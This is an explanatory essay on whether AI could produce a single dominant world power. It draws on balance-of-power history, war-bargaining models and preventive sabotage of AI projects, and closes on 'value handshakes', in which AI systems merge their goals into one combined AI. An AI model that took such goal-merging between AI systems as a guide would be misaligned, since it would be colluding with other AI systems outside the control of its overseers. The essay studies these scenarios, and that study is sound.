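Segal reports that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea each hope to gain an advantage in some part of the AI industry, such as chips, energy or data centres, so they depend less on Washington and Beijing. They also hope that using AI widely will matter as much as inventing it. Segal doubts these efforts will produce a multipolar AI world. If frontier models keep needing enormous amounts of money and electricity, and AI begins to improve itself, these countries may never catch up.

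Companies could also act against states. Segal points out that they could cut a weaker country off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. But higher spending doesn't settle whether companies or governments are in charge. After Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while the American military was using Anthropic's Claude in its operations in Iran.

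The states best able to resist an AI leader may have little reason to join a coalition at first, because their nuclear weapons protect them. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect AI to weaken that protection through better missile defence or cyberattacks that stop an opponent from retaliating. Nuclear powers would then need allies again. If they realised this only when the leader's defences were nearly complete, they might have too little time to form a coalition, and they would have to consider attacking while their weapons still worked.

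## States systems that became empires and those that did not

Theories of the balance of power rest mostly on the history of Europe, where several great powers survived every attempt at conquest. Elsewhere, groups of independent states have often ended up under one empire. If that is the usual outcome, Europe's experience is a poor guide to whether several AI powers would survive.

### Testing the theory outside Europe

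In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined whether the theory holds outside modern Europe. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007), explains the method and presents eight case studies. Two are about the rise of Rome. The others cover the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, ancient India, China's warring states, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

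The book counts a group of states as a system if each has to take the others' behaviour into account. It places each system on a scale from full independence, through control by one state over the foreign policy of others, to a single empire. A system counts as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily.

A state counts as balancing only if it is trying to stop a power that might come to dominate the whole system. Siding with that power to defeat a local rival counts as bandwagoning. Kaufman and his co-editors looked at whether states tried to balance as well as at the outcome, because states might try and still fail.

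In these cases, they write, the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". There were exceptions, such as the Greek cities that fought off Persia in 480 and 479 BC. But the usual form of the theory predicts that domination by one power will be rare everywhere.

A hegemon in this sense has far less control than a singleton would. Rome controlled the Mediterranean but never conquered the Parthian Empire to its east or most of the Germanic tribes. Korea accepted a lower rank than China for centuries but kept its own kings. These cases are therefore better evidence that power tends to become very unequal than that one power tends to absorb all the others.

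Some versions of the theory apply only to states that share land borders and have no strong power across the sea to help them. Kaufman and colleagues reply that most of the systems they studied fit that description most of the time. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a 2009 blog post about a review of four books, accepts that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. A weaker version might hold up if it described the pressures on states without predicting that a balance would result. That version would still be useful for many purposes, but not for judging whether several powers are likely to last.

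The sample is also small. Even if one power had come to dominate all seven systems, and the results were independent, a 65% chance of domination in each would produce that outcome about 5% of the time. But several of the systems are connected. Persia took over lands that Assyria had ruled and then fought the Greeks, whom Rome later conquered, and East Asia after 1300 inherited the Chinese empire that the warring states had become. Counting each connected group once leaves four cases, and a 47% chance in each would produce domination in all four about 5% of the time. All seven systems were also farming societies without nuclear weapons, in which capturing land added directly to a state's power.

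### How Qin conquered the other Chinese states

Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* compares China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. Hui also wrote the book's chapter on China, so the two are not independent evidence. For the first three centuries, China behaved much as the theory predicts. Chu, Jin, Wu, Wei and Qi each grew powerful, but coalitions, internal quarrels or overexpansion stopped each of them. By 357 BC the Chinese system had lasted about as long as Europe's had by 1800, and it would have looked just as durable.

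Qin, in the far west, had been one of the weaker great powers and had recently lost territory to Wei. In 356 BC it began to copy its rivals' reforms and apply them more thoroughly. It replaced aristocrats with officials chosen on merit and extended its administration through counties and villages to individual households. It gave land to every registered man, taxed most of what he produced beyond subsistence, and conscripted him. Soldiers who won battles received land and honours.

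Before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51. Other states allied in response only eight times, and Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances.

Hui gives several reasons why the other states didn't unite against Qin. They were busy attacking one another, in 27 of the same 95 wars. Qin also wasn't obviously the main danger, because Qi was stronger until about 288 BC. In 284 BC an alliance crushed Qi. This was the kind of balancing against a leading power recommended in the theory, but it ruined one of the states best able to resist Qin.

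Qin worked hard to keep its rivals apart. In 312 BC it was weaker than the allied states of Qi and Chu, so it offered Chu 600 *li* (about 300 km) of territory to abandon Qi. Chu agreed but received only six *li*. Chu's furious king attacked Qin twice without help from Qi and lost badly. Qin also slaughtered defeated armies so its rivals couldn't recover, and bribed officials in Zhao to get a capable general dismissed before a decisive battle in 260 BC.

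By 257 BC Qin held about half of the system's territory. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, a power with more than half of all resources can defeat everyone else. An alliance could still beat Qin in 247 BC, when a general from Wei commanded all the allied forces. Qin then paid officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him and the alliance fell apart. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and Qi, one at a time.

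Qin's final conquests took nine years, after 126 years of preparation. Each state it conquered had its own officials and tax system, which Qin could turn into its own prefectures and counties. Rebellions destroyed the new empire after only 15 years, but the Han dynasty rebuilt it with the same administrative system.

China later divided and reunited many times. It was unified for 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BC and 1911, or about 54% of the time. If we treat that as a long-run average, the formula for the two rates implies that a unified China was about 87% as likely to break up in a given year as a divided China was to reunite. A singleton might break up less often, because it would not have dangerous neighbours as the unified dynasties did.

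### Why nobody conquered Europe

Hui thinks Europe's would-be conquerors were much worse organized than Qin. France and the Habsburgs, the family that ruled Spain, Austria and many other territories, relied on hired soldiers, loans and the sale of government jobs. Mercenaries mutinied when their pay was late. Lenders demanded control of future taxes, and officials who had bought their posts kept part of the revenue. Both sides were often nearly bankrupt and unable to defeat each other, which Hui describes as a balance of weaknesses.

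The Habsburg emperor Charles V came closest to ruling Europe in the 16th century, but he acquired most of his lands through inheritance and marriage. He governed them as separate kingdoms and had to divide his forces among the Ottomans, France and the Protestant princes of Germany. When he abdicated, he split his lands between his son and his brother. France under Louis XIV later became the strongest state in Europe, but coalitions of middle-sized states stopped it from ruling the continent.

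The French Revolution abolished many of the old financial arrangements and introduced conscription and promotion by merit. Napoleon's France resembled Qin much more than Charles's empire had, and by 1810 it dominated most of the continent.

Hui gives several reasons why Napoleon failed to conquer Europe. France's sudden transformation alarmed the other powers, whereas Qin had overtaken its rivals gradually. The states France conquered had weaker administrations, so they were harder to absorb. Britain could borrow cheaply and used its money to lure away French allies.

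France also depended on those allies far more than Qin had depended on its allies. Napoleon took 600,000 troops to Russia in 1812, about half of them from allies. Qin had raised the same number from its own population to invade Chu, although France alone probably had more people than all the warring states together. Because Napoleon needed defeated countries to fight for him, he had to leave Prussia and Austria strong enough to turn against him later.

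On this account, Europe nearly became a single empire as China did, and avoided it partly because of timing. But the explanation is hard to test, because Hui identifies the better reforms after seeing which states won. Other Chinese states made similar reforms and lost. China and Europe also differed in many other ways, including geography, though Hui doubts that geography was decisive, since mountain ranges and great rivers divided the Chinese states too.

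### A simulation of the effects of geography

The geographer Jared Diamond made the best-known geographic argument, that mountains, forests and a jagged coastline kept Europe divided, while China had a large, connected heartland. Critics reply that China is more rugged than Europe. About a third of China's traditional farming area lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe.

To test the argument, Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about a day's walk from centre to edge. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BC. The simulation then runs in five-year steps until AD 1500. At each step, a hexagon with better farmland is more likely to get into a conflict with one of its neighbours. If the two belong to different states, the first state wins the disputed hexagon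 with probability

*Y*₁ / [(*Y*₁ + *Y*₂)(1 + *b*)],

where *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the total farm output of the two states and *b* measures how much terrain and climate hinder an attacker. Suppose that one state has 60 units of output and the other has 30. On easy ground, where *b* is 0, the larger state wins 67% of the time and the smaller one 33%. In very rugged country, where *b* is 2, the chances are 22% and 11%, and two times out of three neither side gains anything. Conflict across the sea is rarer than on land, and a state can use only a third of the resources it has on the other side.

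Hexagons on a state's border can also break away, and are more likely to if the terrain is difficult or the state has a long frontier. Barriers therefore make conquest slower and break-up more frequent.

Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors ran each version of the model 30 times.

| Version of the model | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Real terrain, climate, seas and farmland | Almost completely unified by 1500 | Still has an effective number of about five states |
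| No barriers | Unifies first | Unifies a few centuries later |
| Equally good farmland everywhere, with barriers | Almost the same as with real farmland | Almost the same as with real farmland |
| No barriers and equally good farmland | Unifies at about the same pace as Europe | Unifies at about the same pace as China |

The location of either the barriers or the good land is enough to make China unify first. China's best early farmland lay together on a flat northern plain, so a state that united the plain had more resources than any of its neighbours, which had rougher land. Europe's good land is scattered among several regions of similar size, so several middle-sized states grew up at once. Removing the barriers also stops hexagons from breaking away, so the versions without barriers show how fast regions unify but are weak evidence of whether a unified region would stay that way.

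Rome is the obvious exception in Europe. In the simulation, better harvests around the Mediterranean made the states there only slightly larger, and a military advantage for Rome didn't produce an empire. With both changes, large Mediterranean empires appeared, but they seldom spread beyond the Alps. This fits the view that Rome needed an unusual combination of advantages, such as gaining control of the whole Mediterranean before many rivals could appear.

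In another test, the simulation started from the map of AD 250, when Rome still ruled much of Europe and China had split into three kingdoms. When the simulated Roman Empire collapsed, no successor restored it, but China reunited after every collapse. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues quote the historian Walter Scheidel, who observes that Europe after Rome had "multiple states that did not dramatically differ in terms of capabilities". A ruler who wanted to rebuild the empire would have faced several rivals of roughly his own strength.

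The model leaves out alliances, strategy, reforms and new weapons. Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors expect that adding alliances would strengthen their result. In Europe a threatened state could find several partners of similar size, but in China no state could match the power on the northern plain, so weaker states had more reason to submit. They haven't tested this expectation, and the history of Qi and Qin counts against it, because Qin's rivals were strong enough to resist for over a century.

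The simulation also doesn't produce anything like the Mongol Empire. At first it put empires in Argentina and the eastern United States, and large states in Africa south of the Sahara that never existed. The results for those regions improved after the team added the slow spread of maize, the use of bird droppings as fertilizer in Peru, and the effects of tropical disease. These changes are reasonable, but the team chose them to fix known errors, so the better match is weak evidence for the model. In the basic version, one state comes to dominate China only around AD 500, about 700 years after Qin's conquests. The model can explain why China was likely to unify eventually, but not why Qin succeeded when it did.

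### Whether the same conditions would hold among AI powers

If geography explains why Europe stayed divided, European history is a poor guide to AI powers, because mountains do not slow cyberattacks. If Hui is right, it is more useful to ask how well an AI power could mobilize its resources and whether it could keep its rivals from uniting.

**Administrative capacity.** A state that used loyal AI copies as officials, soldiers and workers could be better organized than Qin. AI companies now have some of the Habsburgs' weaknesses, because they depend on investors, cloud providers and a few chip suppliers that could refuse to support an attempt at domination. A company or government that owned its chips and power plants, and ran them with its own AI, would avoid these weaknesses.

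Separate networks, unfamiliar software, hardware that an attacker can't reach and nuclear weapons could all protect AI powers from attack. Distance would still matter to a power that had to send soldiers or robots to seize a data centre. But geographic barriers such as the Alps stayed the same for centuries, whereas a single discovery in missile defence or hacking might remove one of the barriers between AI powers in a few weeks.

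**Outside powers.** Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio's argument that newcomers from the edges of Europe, especially Russia and the United States, repeatedly restored its balance of power. Competition in AI is already worldwide, so no comparable group of large countries remains outside it. New companies could still enter, as xAI did, unless a leader controlled the supply of chips. A nuclear-armed country without its own frontier AI could also help resist a leader. But powers from the edge of a system can also conquer it, as Qin did from the western edge of the Chinese system and Rome did from the edge of a system centred farther east.

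**Ease of absorbing the conquered.** A data centre that could run the victor's AI within a day would be even easier to absorb than a Chinese state with its tax records intact. People would be harder to absorb. Kaufman and his co-editors note that people attached to a local identity tend to resist foreign rule. Spanish guerrillas fought Napoleon's occupation for years after he defeated Spain's regular armies. Napoleon needed the people he conquered as soldiers and taxpayers. An AI power whose robots did the fighting and the work would not need a conquered people's cooperation, so it would have less reason to spare a rival that might recover.

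## War and arms races as routes to a single power

Qin became the only power in China by winning wars. The fighting harmed Qin as well as its victims, so both sides could have gained by agreeing to a settlement that reflected Qin's strength instead of fighting. If powers always reached such settlements, none would have to conquer the rest. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) tried to explain why powers sometimes fail to reach them.

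### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two powers, A and B, are dividing something with a total value of 1, such as territory or the world's supply of chips. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. War is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both prefer a settlement that gives A a share *x* if

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

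The bargaining range consists of the settlements both sides prefer to war. If A would win with probability 0.6 and each side would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting, the range includes any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. The range is as wide as the two losses added together, so more destructive weapons leave more room for a deal.

Peace doesn't guarantee that power stays divided. If A had a 95% chance of winning a war, it would refuse any share below 0.85, and B would still be better off conceding that much than fighting.

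### Hidden strength

Fearon describes two people dividing $100 who can each pay $20 to fight for all of it. If both know the odds are even, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. If each is sure of winning, each demands at least $80, and no split satisfies both.

Rival powers could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Some information also loses its value once a rival has it. If a power revealed the software flaw it planned to exploit, its rival would soon repair it.

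Even a cautious power may then risk war. Suppose that war costs each side 0.1, and B thinks A's probability of winning is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. If B offers A 0.7, A accepts either way, and B keeps 0.3. If B offers only 0.3, a weak A accepts and leaves B with 0.7, but a strong A fights and leaves B with 0.1. The low offer is worth 0.4 to B on average, rather than 0.3, so B makes it despite a 50% chance of war.

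In this example, B takes the risk only because the two possible values of A's strength differ by more than 0.2, the combined cost of war. Monitoring can therefore prevent this kind of war without being perfect, as long as it is accurate enough to make the safe offer more attractive than the risky one. AI could help by estimating a rival's strength from satellite photographs of data centres or from intercepted messages.

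AI could also make rivals harder to assess. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, mention a "fog of war machine" that would hide a country's real capabilities behind elaborate deceptions. Even without such deception, outside observers would struggle to predict which disputes would end in war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

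Learning more about a rival can make war more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Similarly, AI monitoring might reveal that a rival is weaker than it claimed, but also that it is about to become much stronger.

### Stakes that seem impossible to divide

In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and nobody proposed dividing the throne by having two kings rule in alternate years. Fearon thinks truly indivisible stakes are rare, because rivals can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts.

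Powell goes further and argues that indivisible stakes never explain a war by themselves. If A would win a war with probability 0.6, the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds. The lottery would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 if they fought. But the loser would still have its army and could reject the result. Supremacy over the whole world may be the hardest stake to divide, and a power that lost a lottery for it would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

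### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

A commitment problem arises when one side will later have a reason to break a deal that would benefit both. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ this year but will fall to *p*₂ next year and stay there, because B is growing faster. Let *d* be the value both sides place on next year relative to this one. If all years together, including this one, are worth 1, this year is worth 1 − *d* and all later years are worth *d*.

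If A attacks now, it can expect *p*₁ − *a*. If it waits, the most that B can offer this year is everything, which is worth 1 − *d*. From next year on, B could get 1 − *p*₂ − *b* by fighting, so it will never settle for less, and A can hope for at most *p*₂ + *b*. A therefore attacks when

*p*₁ − *a* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p*₂ + *b*).

Suppose that *d* is 0.9, war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and A's chance of winning is 0.8 now. Attacking now is worth 0.7 to A. If A's chance will fall to 0.3, waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so A attacks. If it will fall only to 0.6, waiting could be worth 0.73, and A has no need to attack. A attacks if its chance will fall below about 0.57.

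The formula assumes that B will later give A the best terms B could accept. If B instead drove the hardest possible bargain, A would get only *p*₂ − *a* from next year on. Even if A's chance fell only to 0.6, waiting would then be worth 0.55, so A would attack.

Fearon stresses that a declining power, A, may fight a rising power, B, even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Both sides can understand each other perfectly and prefer a deal to war, but B can't commit itself to being generous once it is stronger. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

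According to Powell, a surprise first strike fits the same pattern, because a power that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

### How rapid AI progress would change the calculation

Rapid progress could make A's chance of winning fall further in a single year, and it could either raise or lower the cost of war. In the table, A's chance starts at 0.8 and *d* is 0.9.

| Change in A's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Value of attacking now | Highest value of waiting | Does A attack? |
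|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.3 in a year | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.46 | Yes |
| Falls to 0.3 over ten years | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | No |
| Falls to 0.6 in a year | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.73 | No |
| Falls to 0.6 in a year | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Falls to 0 in a year | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.46 | No |
| Falls to 0 in a year | 0.4 now, but nothing to B later | 0.40 | 0.10 | Yes |

The same loss of strength is much less dangerous when it takes ten years, because B can compensate A a little at a time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates how faster change would affect diplomacy. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

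A sudden shift also leaves B almost no time to make concessions. As that time shrinks toward zero, *d* approaches 1 and the condition for war becomes *p*₁ − *p*₂ > *a* + *b*. A then attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than the combined cost of war.

Cyberattacks and robot armies could reduce what each side loses by fighting, and even a modest shift in power would then be enough to cause a war. Nuclear weapons increase those losses. If each side would lose 0.4 in a war, A doesn't attack even when it expects to have no chance of winning later, because B will still want to avoid a war. But A does attack if AI will soon let B disarm A without retaliation, as in the last row.

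A power that has already fallen behind is less dangerous because it has little chance of winning now. If its chance is 30% and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, attacking is worth 0.20. If that chance were about to fall to zero, waiting would be worth at most 0.19, so attacking would still be slightly better for the follower.

Chips pose a further problem because they strengthen whoever receives them, as do the resources that a threatened state cedes to a leader. Powell describes Fearon's earlier result that the two sides still avoid war as long as small concessions change the odds of winning only slightly. War can break out if a small concession changes the odds sharply, as when it gives one side a mountain pass. In one version of Powell's model, where war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, war requires a jump of at least 0.25 in the probability of winning. An AI power might make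 such a jump if a few more data centres let it automate its research.

A rising power could avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. European states once called this compensation, when a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. The leading AI developer's government could similarly give a rival chips or access to its best models.

Aschenbrenner proposes something close to this in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal, partly to avoid a final attempt to sabotage American AI. China would accept limits on the technology, and the United States would share the benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. But China would no longer have the power to enforce that promise, so it might trust an earlier offer more, especially one that left it in control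 of some of the chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A declining power might be able to stop its rival's rise without a full war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that any state that tries to dominate the world through AI will face sabotage from its rivals. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

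Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have reason to interfere with a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, whether or not the rival could control it. If it could, the other states would be at its mercy. If it couldn't, everyone would be in danger. The other states could start with secret operations to spoil a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to pull ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI states are already in this position.

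To keep the threat from causing a larger war, they also suggest that states announce in advance which steps they would take and in what order, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them. As precedents for preventive action, they cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. The United States carried out neither, and the Soviet Union and China both built nuclear weapons.

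In the bargaining model, successful sabotage keeps A's chance of winning from falling, with smaller losses than war, but perhaps not for long. If a leader is four months ahead and sabotage sets it back six months, the follower gains a two-month lead, and the former leader then has the same reason to attack. Repeated attacks could keep the two sides close together or escalate out of control.

Sabotage and bombing have mostly delayed nuclear programmes rather than ended them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq began a larger secret programme. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, didn't stop Iran from enriching uranium. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, during a 12-day war between Israel and Iran. A delay of a few years helped the attackers a lot because they already had nuclear weapons. In an AI race, a follower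 that sabotaged the leader would have to use the delay to catch up.

The threat also depends on rivals knowing when to carry it out. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI models improve every few weeks, and no particular model marks the start of a bid for domination. Hendrycks and colleagues list choosing the threshold for an attack among the problems with no neat technical solution. A state that set its threshold too low would attack ordinary commercial projects, while if it set the threshold too high, the leader might already be able to defend itself.

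Leaders could also protect their projects from covert sabotage by cutting them off from the internet, vetting their staff and spreading the work over many sites. Rivals would then have to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles at a country that may have nuclear weapons, so the threat would be much harder to believe.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats preventive war as one of the main dangers of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks. It argues that nations would be tempted to attack if they merely believed that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Similarly, if one nuclear power seemed able to find a rival's submarines and missile launchers, the rival might put its forces on hair-trigger alert, even if the impression was wrong.

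According to the paper, a small lead would probably not be decisive. If AI improves by small steps, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so a close follower has little reason to attack. A country falling far behind would be the most tempted to sabotage the leader, but it might also find the leader's systems hardest to reach.

### Paying for an arms race

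Powell describes a commitment problem that doesn't need a shift in power. Two states can deter each other by spending heavily on arms every year, or one can attack and, if it wins, stop paying. In his model, if both states are very patient and attacking brings no military advantage, at least one prefers war when

cost of war < combined spending on deterrence,

with both measured as a share of the two states' total resources. If deterrence uses up 30% of those resources every year and war would permanently destroy 20%, at least one state does better by fighting. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953. He wrote that paying to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely might "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship.

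An arms race can also remove weaker powers without a war. Suppose staying at the AI frontier costs $50 billion a year, the cost triples annually, and no country will spend more than 5% of its annual output on it. A country with an output of $3 trillion drops out after one year. One with $20 trillion lasts about 2.7 years, and one with $30 trillion about 3.1.

Fast-growing costs therefore eliminate small competitors quickly, but the largest country outlasts the second largest only briefly. The country with $30 trillion would be alone at the frontier for only about four months before it reached its own limit. If the cost grew by 10% a year instead, that country would be alone for more than four years.

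A country can drop out of an arms race and keep its independence. If it can defend itself for a third of what an attacker has to spend, it can survive against a rival three times its size. American estimates in the 1980s put Soviet military spending at around 15% of output, compared with about 6% in the United States. Economists disagree about how much this spending contributed to the Soviet collapse in 1991. Russia lost its superpower status and its control over its neighbours, but it kept its nuclear weapons, and the United States never gained control over it.

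### Whether war leaves fewer powers

Powell (2013), in *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power*, studies a government that shares its country with an armed opposition. In each period the government makes the opposition an offer and decides how quickly to disarm it, and the opposition can accept or fight. Powell finds that the government always tries to become the only armed power if it has "coercive power", roughly the ability to make fighting less rewarding for the opposition.

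Whether the government disarms the opposition peacefully depends on how much extra wealth the country would produce once only one side was armed. If the gain is small, the government buys off the opposition and disarms it as fast as it can without a fight. If the gain is large, it fights, probably because buying off an opponent takes time. Suppose a war would bring control nine years sooner but cost 3 units of wealth. If control is worth 0.2 units a year, those nine years are worth only 1.8 units, and the government should wait. At 0.5 units a year, they are worth 4.5, and the government should fight.

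Between AI powers, the gain might include everything they now spend on deterring one another, plus the trade and investment that the danger of war had prevented. A leader that could steadily weaken its rivals would then end up as the only power whether it bought them off or fought them. But rival states can find allies more easily than a rebel group can, and a leader that bought off its rivals might have to give them chips that made them stronger.

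Governments also sometimes prefer to let an armed group survive. Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos (2013) found in *The Monopoly of Violence* that paramilitaries in Colombia tended to survive where they delivered votes to politicians with similar views. A government might likewise tolerate a powerful AI company that helped its politicians win votes.

Fazal (2004) found in *State Death in the International System* that states caught between two rivals are especially likely to disappear. Each rival fears that the other will take the territory between them, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Taiwan is in a somewhat similar position now, because the United States and China each fear that the other will control its chip factories. According to Knowt's student notes on the article, 50 of 202 states died between 1816 and 2003, most of them violently, and a state's power was only weakly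 linked to its survival.

According to the publisher's summary of Fazal's *State Death*, half the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist, but countries have rarely disappeared since 1945. If nearly all the losses came before 1945, a country on the 1816 map had about a 0.5% chance of disappearing each year until then.

These state deaths are weak evidence about the number of great powers. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, define state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy, which can happen to a tiny state as easily as to a large one. A state's death also doesn't always make another state larger. Lemke, in *How States Die*, counts Somalia as a state death, although no foreign power took over the country when its government collapsed in 1991.

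Historians usually count seven great powers before the Second World War, in 1939, and two superpowers after it. Germany, Italy and Japan lost the war, and Britain and France came out of it much weaker. But the war also ended two attempts at conquest, and the winners soon became rivals. Since 1816, no war has left one power in control of the world. If the yearly risk of that outcome was constant, 200 years without it is strong evidence only against risks above about 1.5% a year.

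### The fall in conquest since 1945

Fazal attributes the rarity of state death since 1945 partly to changing norms about conquest. Small states have also become safer places to live and more attractive to create. In *Membership Has Its Privileges*, Fazal and Griffiths (2014) found that secessionist movements became significantly more common after 1945, and they argue that changes in security, economics and norms raised the benefits of being a state.

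Nuclear weapons and the growing share of wealth that comes from skills and trade, which an invader can't easily seize, may also have contributed to the fall in conquest. These causes are hard to separate because they all changed at about the same time. Russia's annexation of Ukrainian territory since 2014 shows that norms don't stop every attempt at conquest.

AI could weaken each of these protections. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from countries that objected to its conquests. Better missile defence would make conquest safer, and data centres that a conqueror could easily reuse would make it more rewarding.

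But a leader wouldn't have to annex its rivals. The United States overthrew Iraq's government in 2003 without annexing the country, and Lemke treats this as the dismantling of a state. An AI leader could do less, destroying its rivals' data centres and weapons and forbidding them to rebuild. Such a war could leave the world with only one power even if every UN member survived it.

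## Negotiated mergers and shared goals among AI systems

Two powers can also become one by agreement. In a value handshake, AI systems that might otherwise fight adopt a combined goal that weights each system's original goals by its bargaining strength. If such deals were easy to make and reliable, a world of many powerful AIs could come under one power without a war.

The blogger Scott Alexander described the idea in 2018, in a passage that LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes at length. He imagined a human-made AI whose goal was to turn the universe into paperclips meeting an alien AI whose goal was to turn it into thumbtacks. A war would waste resources and could leave the winner too weak to face a third AI, and the loser might do enormous damage before it was destroyed. If both knew that the first AI had a 60% chance of winning, they could instead rewrite themselves as a single AI that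 made paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. According to Issawiki's page on the post, *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander published it on 1 April, which let him deny that he meant it seriously.

The idea is at least ten years older. In the mailing-list message *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs to two companies that can either trade, and pay the costs of using a market, or merge, and pay the costs of managing a larger company. Two AIs could avoid most of these costs by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. They would need to check its goals only once, while building it. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

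### Merging compared with dividing the resources

Suppose two AIs, A and B, could fight a war over 100 units of resources. A would win with probability 60%, and the war would destroy 20% of the resources. Fighting gives A 0.6 × 80 = 48 units on average and B 0.4 × 80 = 32. A combined AI that devoted 60 units to A's goal and 40 to B's would be better for both.

A treaty that gave A 60 units and B 40 would do exactly as well as a merger if neither side had to guard its share, every unit were equally useful for both goals, and the balance of strength never changed.

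If each side had to spend a tenth of its share on defence against the other, the treaty would leave them with only 54 and 36, and a merger would recover the 10 spent on defence. A merger would also let them face a third power together without the risk that one would desert the other.

A merger can also put resources to better use. Suppose that half the units are iron mines and half are copper mines. An iron mine adds 1.5 to A's goal or 0.5 to B's, and a copper mine does the reverse. A treaty that split both kinds of mine 60–40 would still be worth 60 to A and 40 to B. A combined AI could use all the iron for A's goal and all the copper for B's, which would be worth 75 to each. But two separate AIs could get the same result by trading A's 30 copper mines for B's 20 iron mines. Merging is better only if trading uses up resources or if each side hides what its mines are worth.

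Merging may help most when strength is shifting. In the earlier example of a declining power, A could expect 0.7 from attacking now and at most 0.46 from waiting, because B couldn't promise to be generous once it was stronger. If both handed control to an AI that would always give 0.8 of the total to A's goal and 0.2 to B's, A would do better than by attacking, and B would do better than the 0.1 it could expect from a war. This works only if B can't undo the merger once it is stronger.

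### How to combine two goals

The economist John Harsanyi (1955) worked out what a combined goal has to look like in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that A, B and the combined AI all maximise expected utility, agree on the probability of every event, and that the combined AI prefers any option that both A and B prefer. Its goal must then be a weighted sum,

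*U* = *w*ₐ*U*ₐ + *w*ᵦ*U*ᵦ,

where *U*ₐ and *U*ᵦ measure how well an outcome serves A and B, and *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are the weights.

The weights aren't the same as shares. If each side's utility is simply the number of units it gets, an AI that maximises 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* will give all 100 units to A, because each unit adds more to the total when A gets it. B would do better to fight. One solution is a lottery with the same odds as a war, as in Powell's answer to indivisible stakes. In a merger, the loser couldn't reject the result, because the combined AI would already hold both sides' resources.

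If extra resources matter less to a side the more it already has, the weights can produce a division without a lottery. For example, if each side's utility is the logarithm of its share, the sum 0.6 ln *a* + 0.4 ln *b* is largest when 0.6/*a* = 0.4/*b*, which gives A 60 units and B 40.

Harsanyi's result requires the two sides to agree about probabilities, and rival powers often won't. The AI researcher Andrew Critch found in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that when the two sides disagree, a machine that serves both as well as possible must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. It must also shift weight over time toward the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

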